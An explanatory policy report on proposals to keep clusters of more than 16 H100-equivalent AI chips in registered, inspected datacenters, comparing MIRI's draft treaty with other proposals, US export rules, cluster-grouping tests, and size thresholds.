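# Confining Large Stocks of AI Chips to Licensed Datacenters, and What to Do About Chips Already Deployed

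## What a datacenter-only rule for AI chips is, and why it has been proposed

A datacenter-only rule would require anyone who holds a large collection of AI chips to keep it in a facility that is registered with the government and open to inspectors. Researchers have proposed such a rule to help enforce limits on training very powerful AI systems. A single chip on a desk would be exempt, as would nearly all the hardware that individuals own.

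Suppose a company keeps 200 AI chips in its office basement. Once the rule applies, the company can register the basement, if the authority is willing to inspect it there. It can instead move the chips to a registered datacenter and keep using them over the network, or sell them to a buyer who has a lawful place to keep them. Under the most detailed draft, at least, it cannot spread the chips over thirteen small offices to keep each lot under the size limit.

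### The basic terms

An AI chip is a processor built for, or well suited to, training and running AI models. Training is the computation that sets a model's internal numbers, and inference is running the finished model. FLOP is the number of arithmetic operations in a computation, and FLOP/s is the number that hardware performs per second. Hardware speed is usually measured against the NVIDIA H100, a datacenter chip that performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. One H100-equivalent is that much speed, whatever chips supply it.

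The size of a training run is the combined speed of its chips multiplied by how long they run, so a limit on size leads to a rule about chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, calculated that 16 H100s, running at 8-bit precision and half their top speed, would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the size above which their draft agreement bans training. The 200 chips in the basement would reach it in about two months.

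A cluster is a set of chips close enough together, or well enough connected, to work on one job. A covered cluster is one large enough to fall under the rule, which in that draft means more than 16 H100-equivalents, or about $500,000 worth of chips at 2025 prices.

Registration means telling the authority what chips the company holds and where. A licence is conditional permission to house them, which the authority can revoke. Monitoring means ongoing checks on how the chips are used. With a register alone, the authority would know that the company had chips in the basement but not whether they were being used to train a large model.

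### Why location comes first

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training ends, so they limit the computation used in training as a proxy. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons why computation is easier to regulate than data or algorithms: large training runs need buildings and a lot of power, which outsiders can detect; sellers can refuse a buyer; and a law can specify an amount of computation. The hardware also comes from very few companies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, notes in its *Summary* of the draft that NVIDIA designs most AI chips and TSMC fabricates them, using machines that only ASML makes.

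A limit is of little use if nobody can check whether it is being followed. Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that companies report themselves. To check these figures, an inspector has to examine the machines that did the work, and so has to know where they are. Chips could in principle send signed reports on their own activity, a technique called remote attestation. Scher and colleagues regard it as immature, and point out that an owner whose chips nobody can find could decline to install the new firmware it requires.

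Inspectors can't tell what chips are being used for from their location alone, and nearly all the measures in the draft agreement require people or equipment on site. At a declared site, the agreement allows for resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared jobs to see whether the results match. Inspectors could also require slow cables between chips. With 2025 methods, training needs far faster links than inference does, so a cluster with slow links is suitable only for inference. If none of these measures gives enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off, and inspectors keep checking that they stay off.

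The argument so far supports only a register with a right of entry. Requiring the company to move its chips out of the basement depends on a further premise, that inspectors who must be continuously present can cover only a limited number of sites. The draft therefore forbids states from housing chips in so many places that monitoring becomes infeasible. Consolidation also makes a shutdown easier. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, observe that an operator can cut the power to every chip in a facility from a single point, and they treat this as the last resort if all subtler checks fail.

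The duty to move chips would fall mostly on small holders. A large datacenter could stay where it is and remain privately owned if it accepted oversight. Scher and colleagues expect smaller collections to go into bigger facilities while their owners work remotely. They do not consider this very burdensome, since cloud customers already work that way. They are probably right about the computing, but the financial burden is less clear, because a company that bought its own chips to avoid paying rent would now have to pay it.

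Scher and colleagues argue against monitoring only new chips, even though these will soon outnumber old ones, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They also reject voluntary registration because China will assume the US is hiding chips, and the US will assume the same about China. This second argument is about rival governments. Within one country, a regulator backed by courts and search warrants might be able to accept much less certainty.

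The case for the rule has weaknesses, most of which its proponents admit. It holds only while dangerous AI requires a lot of hardware. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, so they pair the chip rule with restrictions on research. Without those restrictions, the rule would eventually have to cover consumer computers, and they think monitoring those might be impossible and would certainly be wrong.

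The rule would also give governments more power. Scher and colleagues concede that centralised computing could serve an authoritarian state, but reply that a race to superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task) would concentrate power far more. This will persuade people who already think superintelligence is near, but for anyone who doubts that, the rule carries the risk of authoritarian use and offers little of the benefit.

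### Monitoring on the chip as the alternative

The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes two ways of using hardware as a check: controlling the movement of chips or changing their design. If design changes worked well enough, a company could keep its chips in its own basement. Scher and colleagues agree that centralisation "might not be strictly necessary" if other means of monitoring existed, but write that for now they see no feasible alternative short of destroying the existing stock.

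Ansari describes three designs:

- Thousands of tiny security blocks spread across the chip, each counting down an allowance of authorised computation. At 10,000 blocks, they would take up less than 1% of an H100. The redundancy is a strength, but every block is physically exposed.
- A separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure, through which all the chip's traffic passes. It is easier to protect, but it is also a single point of failure, and nobody has published what it would cost in performance.
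- The performance counters that H100s already contain. This is the cheapest route and, in Ansari's judgement, the weakest against a determined cheat, because engineers designed the counters for debugging and firmware can reach them.

Ansari would use the existing counters in the near term for domestic regulation, where providers cooperate. This suggests that a state regulating its own law-abiding companies could relax consolidation sooner than two rival powers could.

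For the harder case, Scher and colleagues take their development times from a 2024 report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. The report estimated that mechanisms robust against a capable state that cheats in secret would take two to five years to develop, though less secure versions could be ready within months. Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since that report, so they assume development will still take two to five years. Replacing the old chips with secure ones might then take four years. Retrofitting them might take only one or two, if a good register already tracks where they are. Consolidation could therefore end after three to seven years with retrofitting, or six to nine with replacement.

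Ansari's April 2026 survey gives 18 months to four years for development, plus four years for the chips to spread, but this estimate comes from the same 2024 report. Ansari still classes on-chip metering as research and development, with no working prototypes.

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, is more optimistic, and holds that the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version. One function he describes is using response time to limit how far away a chip can be. A chip that returns a signed message within a thousandth of a second cannot be more than 150 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. He would start with firmware updates and leave more robust solutions to later generations of chips. The objection about firmware above applies here too, because an update binds only the owners who install it, and Scher and colleagues are worried about owners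 who would not.

Monitoring equipment outside the chip may be ready sooner than mechanisms built into it. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Naci Cankaya (2026) judges that devices that record traffic between a datacenter and the outside world can probably be retrofitted, at an upfront cost below 0.01% of the datacenter's. These devices make inspection cheaper, but someone has to install them on site, so the datacenter's location must still be known.

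### The main proposals

MIRI published its draft agreement in November 2025 and has revised it since. The agreement would bind states in a coalition led by the US and China. It would ban the largest training runs, require approval for medium-sized ones, restrict some AI research, track new chips from the factory onwards, and require each state to bring every covered cluster into a declared facility. Another version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would put an international agency with a 15-member council in charge, but states would have nearly the same duty to consolidate their chips.

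*A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and others, appears to rely more on permissions than on restricting where chips are kept. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, including a 2025 plan by Miotti and colleagues that is apparently this one. They list its measures as licences for developers, official approval before training, identity checks on compute providers' customers, a registry of chip locations, on-site inspectors and kill switches, but do not include consolidation of chips. Miotti's earlier, separate *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) centres on a worldwide ban on developing AI systems above an agreed amount of computation.

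Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would cap both training and the speed at which anyone runs a model. In his example of how this could work, companies register large training runs, and chip makers build in controls. A tightly connected cluster of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, roughly a thousand H100s, would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. The example doesn't require anyone to move chips. The company with the basement has about a fifth of that computing speed, so it would not need this permission, but it is at more than twelve times the limit in MIRI's draft.

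Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, and only MIRI's requires consolidation, the strict form of the datacenter-only rule. Seven of the eight include a registry of chip locations, which the strict rule builds on.

### What the law already contains

Ansari's review covers the EU, the US and the UK up to April 2026. None of the instruments in it requires a company to hold a licence for AI chips that it keeps in its own country. The EU's AI Act attaches duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, not to the hardware. The UK tests models by agreement with their developers. US export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, but Ansari notes that they include no way to verify where a chip ends up after the sale.

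The closest thing to a rule about clusters was US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. It required cloud companies to report clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second with fast internal links, or about 100,000 H100s, 500 times as many chips as in the company's basement. A further order revoked it in January 2025. Ansari takes the order as proof that governments can administer such reporting, but concedes that nobody tested the reports against a company determined to mislead. Ansari's conclusion seems too strong for an order that lasted fifteen months. The review does not establish whether any state outside those three jurisdictions licenses chips at home, or whether any has begun to since April.

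## Defining which chips count and when they form one cluster

A company has to be able to work out for itself whether its chips fall under the rule. Scher and colleagues offer the most exact test so far. It covers any group of AI chips that together have more computing speed or more memory than 16 H100s, which have 1,280 GB of memory in total. Chips count as one group if they meet any of these conditions: they are in the same place, connections totalling more than 25 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) join them, or someone has networked them to work on jobs together.

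### Which chips count

The draft defines AI chips as specialised chips "designed primarily for AI computations", and the term may also include other hardware that people can effectively repurpose. The chips must also be made with a 28-nanometre process or a more advanced one. Chip makers reached 28 nanometres around 2011, so this condition excludes very little modern hardware. Scher and colleagues admit that no clear boundary separates AI chips from other chips. They prefer to add up the speed of any hardware in a cluster that could train or run AI models, and they leave a more precise definition to an annex.

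The definition includes NPUs, the small AI processors in phones and laptops. A phone whose NPU performs 35 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about the figure Apple gives for recent iPhones, has roughly 1/56 of an H100's speed on the draft's measure. If there is no minimum speed per chip, a warehouse with a little over 900 such phones would be a covered cluster under a literal reading. Nobody intends that, and the annex could exclude phones.

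US export rules avoid the problem by setting a minimum for each chip. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that they control chips that meet thresholds for speed and for performance density (speed relative to the chip's area). This works for an export rule, which applies to chips as companies ship them. In a rule about clusters, a minimum would exempt slower chips even if a holder had enough of them to match 16 H100s. Whether to set a minimum matters most for graphics cards.

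### Measuring speed

The draft defines an H100-equivalent in two ways, as 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision and as a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,824. TPP, a measure from US export rules, is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. For an H100, that is 989 × 16. At 8-bit precision, an H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on numbers with half as many bits, so its TPP hardly changes. TPP excludes the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros.

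The number 15,824 appears in the definition with two meanings. It is the TPP of one H100 (989 times 16 bits) and, by coincidence, also the combined speed of sixteen H100s in trillions of FLOP/s (989 times 16 chips). The limit for a cluster is 253,184 in TPP. An official who took 15,824 to be the TPP limit would set it sixteen times too low, and the rule would then cover a company with two H100s.

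The two definitions of an H100-equivalent give different results for some newer chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts the TPP of NVIDIA's B300 at roughly 54,000, or 3.4 H100-equivalents. But at 16-bit precision, a B300 is only about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, because NVIDIA's improvements over the previous model were mostly in 4-bit arithmetic. The higher figure presumably applies, since the draft defines a cluster's capacity as the sum of its chips' TPP.

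The draft calls the result "effective computing capacity", but TPP is a peak figure, not the speed that chips reach in practice. An inspector can take it from a specification sheet without measuring how heavily anyone uses the chips.

### The memory limit and some worked examples

Until April 2026 the limit covered only speed, as it still does in If Anyone Builds It's *Article II*. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that separate small sites can train a model together over ordinary internet links, and that the memory limit makes this more expensive and easier to detect. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests trying a memory limit before lowering the size limit, since a lower size limit would make tracking harder and more intrusive. Scher and colleagues still consider memory less important than speed, so the memory limit mainly guards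 against evasion.

"Accelerator memory" means the memory that serves the AI chips, as opposed to the ordinary memory elsewhere in a server. The table applies both limits to some common hardware, assuming each set is in one building. The speeds for the B200, GB200 and MI325X come from National Law Review's approximate TPP figures. The other speeds and all the memory sizes come from the manufacturers' specifications.

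| Hardware | H100-equivalents | Accelerator memory | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two eight-chip H100 servers | 16 | 1,280 GB | No, exactly at both limits |
| Three eight-chip H100 servers | 24 | 1,920 GB | Yes, on both |
| Three eight-chip A100 80GB servers | 7.6 | 1,920 GB | Yes, on memory alone |
| One eight-chip AMD MI325X server | 10.6 | 2,048 GB | Yes, on memory alone |
| 32 Google TPU v6e chips | 30 | 1,024 GB | Yes, on speed alone |
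| One eight-chip B200 server | 18.2 | 1,440 GB | Yes, on both |
| One GB200 NVL72 rack (72 chips) | about 164 | about 13,400 GB | Yes, on both |

The memory limit makes a large difference to owners of older hardware. NVIDIA's A100, introduced in 2020, has under a third of the H100's speed but just as much memory in its 80 GB version. An owner could keep 50 of them in one place under the speed limit alone, but the memory limit reduces that to 16. It also affects some newer chips, because manufacturers have been adding memory quickly. A single MI325X server is well under the speed limit but has 60% more memory than the draft allows.

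The two H100 servers in the first row are a common purchase, so the law should be clear about whether it covers them. They fall outside the definition, which covers clusters "greater than" 16 H100-equivalents. But National Law Review gives the H100 a TPP of 15,832, which matches its 8-bit speed, and sixteen chips at that figure total 253,312, just over the limit. The draft defines the unit as one H100, so the two servers are clearly meant to be excluded, but a statute could remove the ambiguity by setting the limit slightly higher.

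Article V of the draft, which contains the duty to consolidate, also doesn't quite match the definition. It allows chips to stay outside declared facilities if their capacity is "less than" 16 H100-equivalents, so a holder with exactly 16 isn't exempt. It also mentions only speed, so someone with three A100 servers could conclude from it that they were exempt, although the definition covers them. These look like oversights, and a final text could fix both by using the defined term instead of the numbers.

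### When separate chips form one cluster

Being in the same place is the easiest grouping condition to check. The chips don't have to be connected, so the company with 200 H100s in its basement would have a covered cluster even if they were still in their boxes. An inspector only has to count them, and the owner gains nothing by unplugging cables before a visit. The draft doesn't define "physically co-located", but one of its examples of a covered cluster is three H100 servers "residing in the same building", which suggests that the term means in the same building.

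The bandwidth condition covers chips in different buildings joined by a fast line. Scher and colleagues chose 25 Gbit/s because it is faster than internet connections outside datacenters, so ordinary people are unlikely to exceed it by accident. Large institutions might, because some have much faster networks between their own buildings. Suppose a hospital has two H100 servers in its research wing and a third at a clinic a mile away. If its network joins them at 100 Gbit/s, the hospital has a covered cluster, even if no job ever uses all three servers.

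The draft also doesn't specify which connections count toward the 25 Gbit/s limit, which it describes as the sum of the bandwidth between separate machines. Thirty machines in different places, each with a 1 Gbit/s connection, might exceed the limit if every connection is added up, but would be far below it if only the link between any two of them counts.

The condition about working on jobs together has no minimum bandwidth. It is meant to cover chips at separate sites that someone uses as one system despite slow links between them. It is the hardest condition to check because it depends on what the chips are doing. The wording clearly covers splitting one job between two sites, but it may not cover passing whole jobs from a busy site to an idle one.

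The definition begins with a loose phrase, "any set of AI chips or networked cluster". Taken literally, it would cover seventeen H100s in seventeen different cities, which would make the grouping conditions pointless. Other passages show that Scher and colleagues don't mean this. Article V lets smaller groups of chips stay where they are, as long as nobody combines or networks them into a covered cluster, rotates them among sites to defeat monitoring, or uses them for prohibited training. Their notes also describe clusters as sets of interconnected chips. A final text should drop the loose phrase, because a company with chips in many offices would otherwise have to guess how a regulator will read it.

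### Other ways to draw the boundary

The revoked US Executive Order 14110 had a narrower test, which counted machines as one cluster only if they were in a single datacenter and connected at over 100 Gbit/s. This test suited the large training clusters of 2023 and was easy to apply. However, it treated two neighbouring datacenters run by the same operator as separate clusters, no matter how closely they worked together.

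The US export rule that took effect in November 2026 adds up capacity across "linked data centers". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes these as separate sites whose networks let them operate as a single pooled resource. The link can be digital as well as physical, and none of the law firms' summaries mentions a minimum bandwidth. An operator therefore can't get below the rule's limit of 12 million TPP (about 758 H100s) just by dividing capacity between sites. The rule counts only computing provided to companies from China and certain other countries, but a domestic law could borrow the test without that restriction.

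Much then depends on what counts as pooling. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) mentions sites that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data. Two datacenters that only back up each other's files replicate data, even though their chips might never share a job. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the rule as also requiring the sites to work "as a unified whole", which probably excludes simple backups. The rule is so new that nobody has reported how officials apply it. An operator could also change whether its sites count as pooled by changing its software, so the test is a poor basis for deciding where chips must physically be.

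A regulator could instead ignore cables and software and add up all the chips one owner has. The US AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, did something similar for exports. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), it allowed low-volume exports of up to 26.9 million TPP per year to any one recipient. The White House put this at about 1,700 advanced chips. The government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, so there is no record of how well this worked. The allowance also covered only each year's shipments, while a rule about clusters would need to count all the chips a recipient had built up.

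It isn't always obvious who owns a chip. Mondaq notes that different companies may own a datacenter, guard it, own the chips inside and use their computing power. A company can also hold chips through subsidiaries. For corporate groups, the November 2026 rule goes by where a customer's ultimate parent is headquartered, and Katten advises datacenters to track the total computing they provide to each customer group. A domestic rule could likewise count together all the chips held by companies with the same ultimate parent.

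Suppose a company owns five eight-chip H100 servers:

- Two are in one room at its headquarters, with a 400 Gbit/s link between them.
- One is across the street, on a 40 Gbit/s line to headquarters.
- One is in another city, on an ordinary internet connection. It takes whole jobs when the first three are busy.
- A subsidiary in a third city uses the last one for its own work.

The table applies each grouping method to this company, with the same limit of 16 H100-equivalents. The real limits in the US rules were far too high to affect the company.

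| Way of grouping | Most chips counted together | What falls under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 16 | Nothing |
| Scher and colleagues | 24 | The servers at headquarters and across the street |
| Linked data centers | 32 | Those three and the server in the other city |
| Common owner | 40 | All five |

The draft's total could also be 32, if passing on whole jobs counts as working together.

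Grouping by owner covers the most chips and is the only one of these tests that would reveal a company with thousands of chips in small, unconnected lots, so it is useful for a register. Common ownership is a weaker reason to make anyone move their chips, because a subsidiary's eight chips are no more dangerous than eight owned by an unrelated company unless someone uses them together with the group's other chips. A law could therefore use common ownership to decide who has to register, and location and links between chips to decide which chips have to go into a declared facility.

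Scher and colleagues rely partly on a ban on splitting up clusters to keep owners from escaping the rule. Under that ban, two companies with identical holdings could have different obligations. A company that has always kept 16 H100s in each of two cities could leave them there, but one that recently divided a cluster of 32 to escape the rule could not. Regulators would need records of how the chips were previously arranged, and these may not exist for small holders.

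### Shared buildings, spare chips and mixed uses

Many datacenters rent space to several companies. If twenty tenants each keep one eight-chip H100 server in the same building, the building contains 160 H100-equivalents, although no tenant has more than eight. Under the draft, these chips are co-located and form a covered cluster. This seems reasonable for a commercial datacenter, where someone could quickly connect two tenants' machines and inspectors can check all of them in one visit.

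An office tower is a harder case. If four unrelated firms on different floors each have five H100s, the building contains 20, and the firms may not know about each other's chips. Scher and colleagues want a limit that people won't exceed by accident, but here a firm could come under the rule because its neighbour bought chips. A law could avoid this by counting different owners' chips together only if they are in the same machine room or on the same network. But a large holder could then split its chips among front companies, so regulators would need to check who controls each one.

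The draft imposes its duties on states, so it doesn't have to settle whether the landlord or the tenants must register, but a national law would have to. A landlord knows who rents the space and usually how much power they use, but may not know what chips are in the servers. Tenants know about their own chips but not the building's total. The simplest arrangement is probably for the landlord to declare the building, each tenant to report its chips, and the regulator to add them up.

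Under the draft, broken and surplus chips count in full until the coalition's technical body has coordinated certification of their destruction. A company with 16 working H100s and a broken one in storage therefore has 17 and falls under the rule. Without this requirement, a holder could report working chips as broken and then sell them or use them elsewhere. But if a supplier delivers a replacement before collecting the faulty chip, a customer at the limit has a covered cluster for a few days. A short grace period for documented repairs would solve this at little risk.

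The draft also bans destroying AI chips without oversight and salvaging or reselling their parts without permission. Neither ban is explicitly limited to chips from covered clusters, so someone who owned a single dead H100 could not lawfully throw it away. National law could limit both bans to chips already on the register, but some chips would then leave circulation without anyone confirming it.

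Chips that do both AI and other work are harder to deal with, because the draft covers hardware based on what it can do, regardless of how its owner uses it. Its examples of covered clusters include "every supercomputer", so even a machine that only forecasts the weather would need monitoring. El Capitan, a US government supercomputer used to simulate nuclear weapons, could be difficult to monitor. Its chips combine ordinary processors and graphics processors with a single pool of memory, so one can't separate the AI hardware from the rest, and the government has strong reasons to keep foreign inspectors out.

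Exempting machines by their use would burden scientists less, and it has some precedent: the November 2026 export rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems. But the weather service could start training an AI model on the same chips without moving or rewiring anything, so inspectors would still have to check what it was running. Under the draft, states should avoid putting AI chips in the same facilities as unrelated computers, which would make checking easier. Scher and colleagues themselves doubt that this separation is worth the trouble, because datacenters commonly mix the two already. It also wouldn't help with a supercomputer whose AI and non-AI processors are on the same chip.

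## Setting the size threshold

Proposed size limits range from 16 H100s to about 100,000. Much of the gap comes from disagreement over which training runs are dangerous. A regulator can calculate a limit once it has decided which runs are dangerous and how long an unmonitored owner should need to carry one out.

### Calculating the limit

The regulator divides the size of the run by the time allowed and by the usable speed of one chip:

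Number of H100s = FLOP in the training run ÷ (seconds allowed × usable FLOP/s of one H100)

Scher and colleagues start from the H100's speed at 8-bit precision, about 1,979 trillion operations per second, and assume that training uses half of it. The result, 989 trillion, is also the chip's top speed at 16-bit precision. Sixteen H100s then perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ useful operations per second. They would take 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, to reach 10²² FLOP, the size above which the draft agreement requires approval for a training run. The agreement bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit a hundred times higher, which the same chips would take the two years they cite to reach.

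The table repeats the calculation for larger clusters. The last column is roughly the size of the largest training runs of 2025.

| Cluster | 10²² FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years | 20 years | 1,000 years |
| 100 H100s | 28 hours | 12 days | 117 days | 3.2 years | 160 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days | 117 days | 16 years |
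| 10,000 H100s | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days | 1.6 years |

The same formula gives the limit for any other target. If a regulator wanted an unmonitored owner to need two years to complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, it could allow each owner 160 H100s. If it only cared about runs as large as the biggest of 2025, it could allow about 8,000.

The assumptions about speed matter less than the choice of run, but they can change the answer by a factor of two. An owner who trained at 16-bit precision would need four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. An owner with newer chips that support 4-bit arithmetic might need only one, though the resulting model might be worse. The same TPP allows twice as many operations at half the precision, and the draft counts each operation in full.

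The draft also sets a stricter limit on further training of existing models, called post-training. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. The draft lets people keep using these models but bans post-training above 10²³ FLOP. Sixteen H100s would reach that limit in 73 days. Scher and colleagues defend the 16-chip threshold by citing how long 16 H100s would take to reach 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but they omit the time for 10²³ FLOP, although it weakens their case. To keep an unmonitored owner two years away from illegal post-training, the threshold would have to be one or two H100s.

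Owners could also pool clusters that are each under the limit. Ten sites with 16 H100s each could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 73 days if the slow links between them didn't slow the computation. The draft prohibits pooling, and a low limit makes the prohibition easier to enforce because a violator needs more sites and must keep more people quiet. With a limit of 1,000 H100s, two sites could reach the same total within a week.

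### The numbers in existing proposals

Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four leave the thresholds open. A fifth, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and others, would ban training above 10²⁵ FLOP but sets no limit on cluster size. The table shows the other three and the two US rules with a comparable number. It converts FLOP/s to H100 equivalents using the H100's 16-bit speed.

| Source | Limit | H100-equivalents | What happens above it |
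|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | The chips must be in a declared facility, under monitoring |
| *A Narrow Path*, lower limit | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | about 100 | The operator needs a licence |
| US export rule, November 2026 | 12 million TPP | about 758 | Suppliers need a licence to send chips to the datacenter, if it provides this much computing to companies from China and certain other countries |
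| Aguirre, lower limit | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | about 1,000 | The operator needs a licence |
| *A Narrow Path*, upper limit | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | about 10,000 | Ban |
| Aguirre, upper limit | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | about 100,000 | Ban |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁰ operations per second | about 100,000 | The company had to report the cluster |

If the limits in FLOP/s refer to 8-bit operations, they correspond to half as many H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten don't give a precision for the limits from *A Narrow Path* or Aguirre, so a law that borrowed either limit would have to specify a precision or use TPP instead.

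A lower threshold doesn't always mean a stricter rule. MIRI's draft has the lowest threshold but no maximum size, so a datacenter with 100,000 H100s could stay open if it accepted monitoring. *A Narrow Path* would require nothing of someone who owned 50 H100s, but it would apparently prohibit that datacenter. Executive Order 14110 used the same threshold as Aguirre's ban but required only a report.

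The November 2026 rule counts only computing provided to companies from the listed countries, so it does not cover a site with 100,000 H100s and no such customers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), chips already installed at a foreign datacenter can later need authorisation if the operator starts using them for those companies. The 758 figure is therefore a poor precedent for a domestic limit, since the officials who chose it were deciding how much computing a rival's companies should be able to rent.

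The training limits explain much of the remaining spread. Both Aguirre and *A Narrow Path* would require licences for runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and ban them above 10²⁷, a thousand times MIRI's threshold for a ban. At half its stated speed, a cluster just below the lower limit in *A Narrow Path* would need more than six years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. A cluster just below Aguirre's would need under eight months, so its owner could carry out a run that needs a licence on a cluster that doesn't need one. MIRI's draft has a bigger gap, since an unmonitored cluster can pass 10²² FLOP in about a week. Scher and colleagues accept this because they think the runs that 16 H100s can complete in a realistic time probably pose minimal risk.

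### How many sites each limit would cover

A lower size limit means more owners to find and register, and perhaps more chips to move. The best worldwide count of datacenters by size is a few years old. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 datacenters had a power capacity above 0.1 megawatts (MW), including 335 to 1,325 above 10 MW and 110 to 225 above 100 MW. These are 70% confidence intervals, and they cover datacenters of every kind, including those that only run websites or process bank payments.

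Pilz and Heim convert megawatts to chips using the rated power of an eight-chip H100 server, 10.2 kilowatts, which puts about 16,000 H100s in a 20 MW datacenter. A limit of 10,000 H100s then corresponds to roughly 10 MW, and a limit of 100 to roughly 0.1 MW. They don't give the number of sites at 1 MW, but in their estimates the number grows about fivefold for each tenfold drop in size. If that ratio holds at all sizes, one can use it to estimate the missing counts.

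| Limit | Approximate power | Datacenters of any kind above that size, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | perhaps 2,000 to 6,000 |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 |
| 16 H100s | 0.02 MW | perhaps 30,000 to 90,000 |

Koopmanschap and Barten are more cautious about the 1 MW figure, giving only a range of about 1,325 to 30,000. The bottom row is the weakest because it extrapolates below the smallest size Pilz and Heim considered. It also leaves out offices and laboratories that keep three servers in a cupboard and don't call it a datacenter.

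Newer figures are partial and don't show how many small sites exist. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) reports that Microsoft has more than 200 datacenters, Google owns 35 and Apple has about 20. It also cites an estimate that the largest cloud companies have 41% of the world's capacity. Pilz and Heim expected the market to grow by about 10% a year and thought capacity was unlikely to grow by more than 40% a year, even with explosive demand for AI. If the number of sites grew at those rates, after three years it would be about 1.3 to 2.7 times what it was at the start.

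Only a small fraction of these datacenters contained large AI clusters in 2023. The fraction is probably larger now, but nobody seems to have measured it. If it is one in ten, then on the 2023 counts a limit of 10,000 H100s would cover 30 to 130 sites worldwide, a limit of 100 would cover 1,000 to 3,000, and a limit of 16 would cover 3,000 to 9,000. For comparison, Scher and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors over 700 nuclear facilities. A single country would have fewer sites, since Pilz and Heim put roughly a third of all datacenters in the US, a quarter in Europe and a fifth in China.

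Inspectors wouldn't have to keep visiting all of these places, since consolidation would empty many of the small ones. The burden of a low limit is mostly the work of finding the owners and then making sure that new clusters don't form. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that a cluster of 16 H100s "unfortunately probably isn't reliably monitorable". If so, a limit that low would mainly burden owners who obey the law, while the few who meant to break it would have a fair chance of staying hidden.

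A fixed threshold also covers a growing number of ordinary purchases as chips improve. A single B200 server already exceeds 16 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues say the threshold might even have to fall to 8, which is exactly the size of one eight-chip H100 server.

### The dispute over 16

Critics of MIRI's number argue that it is far too low. The largest training runs use about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take 16 H100s almost 2,000 years at 16-bit precision, and 16 H100s don't have enough memory for such a large model anyway. Since these runs haven't caused a catastrophe, the critics say, a much larger cluster must be safe to leave alone. In one version of the argument, the threshold is 64 H100s, which would still need 50 years to train a frontier model after a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

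That calculation comes closer to MIRI's limit if it assumes 8-bit training, which modern chips support and which doubles their speed. With its other assumptions unchanged, it gives 32 H100s, so a critic who demands 50 years of protection would set a threshold only twice MIRI's. The larger disagreement is with people who would accept two years and who regard today's frontier models as the relevant danger, because they can justify thousands of chips.

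MIRI replies that the run to prevent is one of 10²⁴ FLOP, not 5 × 10²⁶. It chose a size slightly below that of some capable models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. MIRI's researchers say that even the frontier models of the time were not yet dangerous in the sense they care about. They argue for a low limit because nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a superintelligence, or an AI that can automate AI research. They compare the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance.

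The usual forecasting tools don't settle where the threshold should be. Scaling laws predict how a model's error on held-out text falls as training grows. But that error doesn't translate directly into what a model can do, and the laws hold only if algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI thinks predictions might become reliable once a halt has stopped progress in both. Until then, it describes its limit as a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is not enough.

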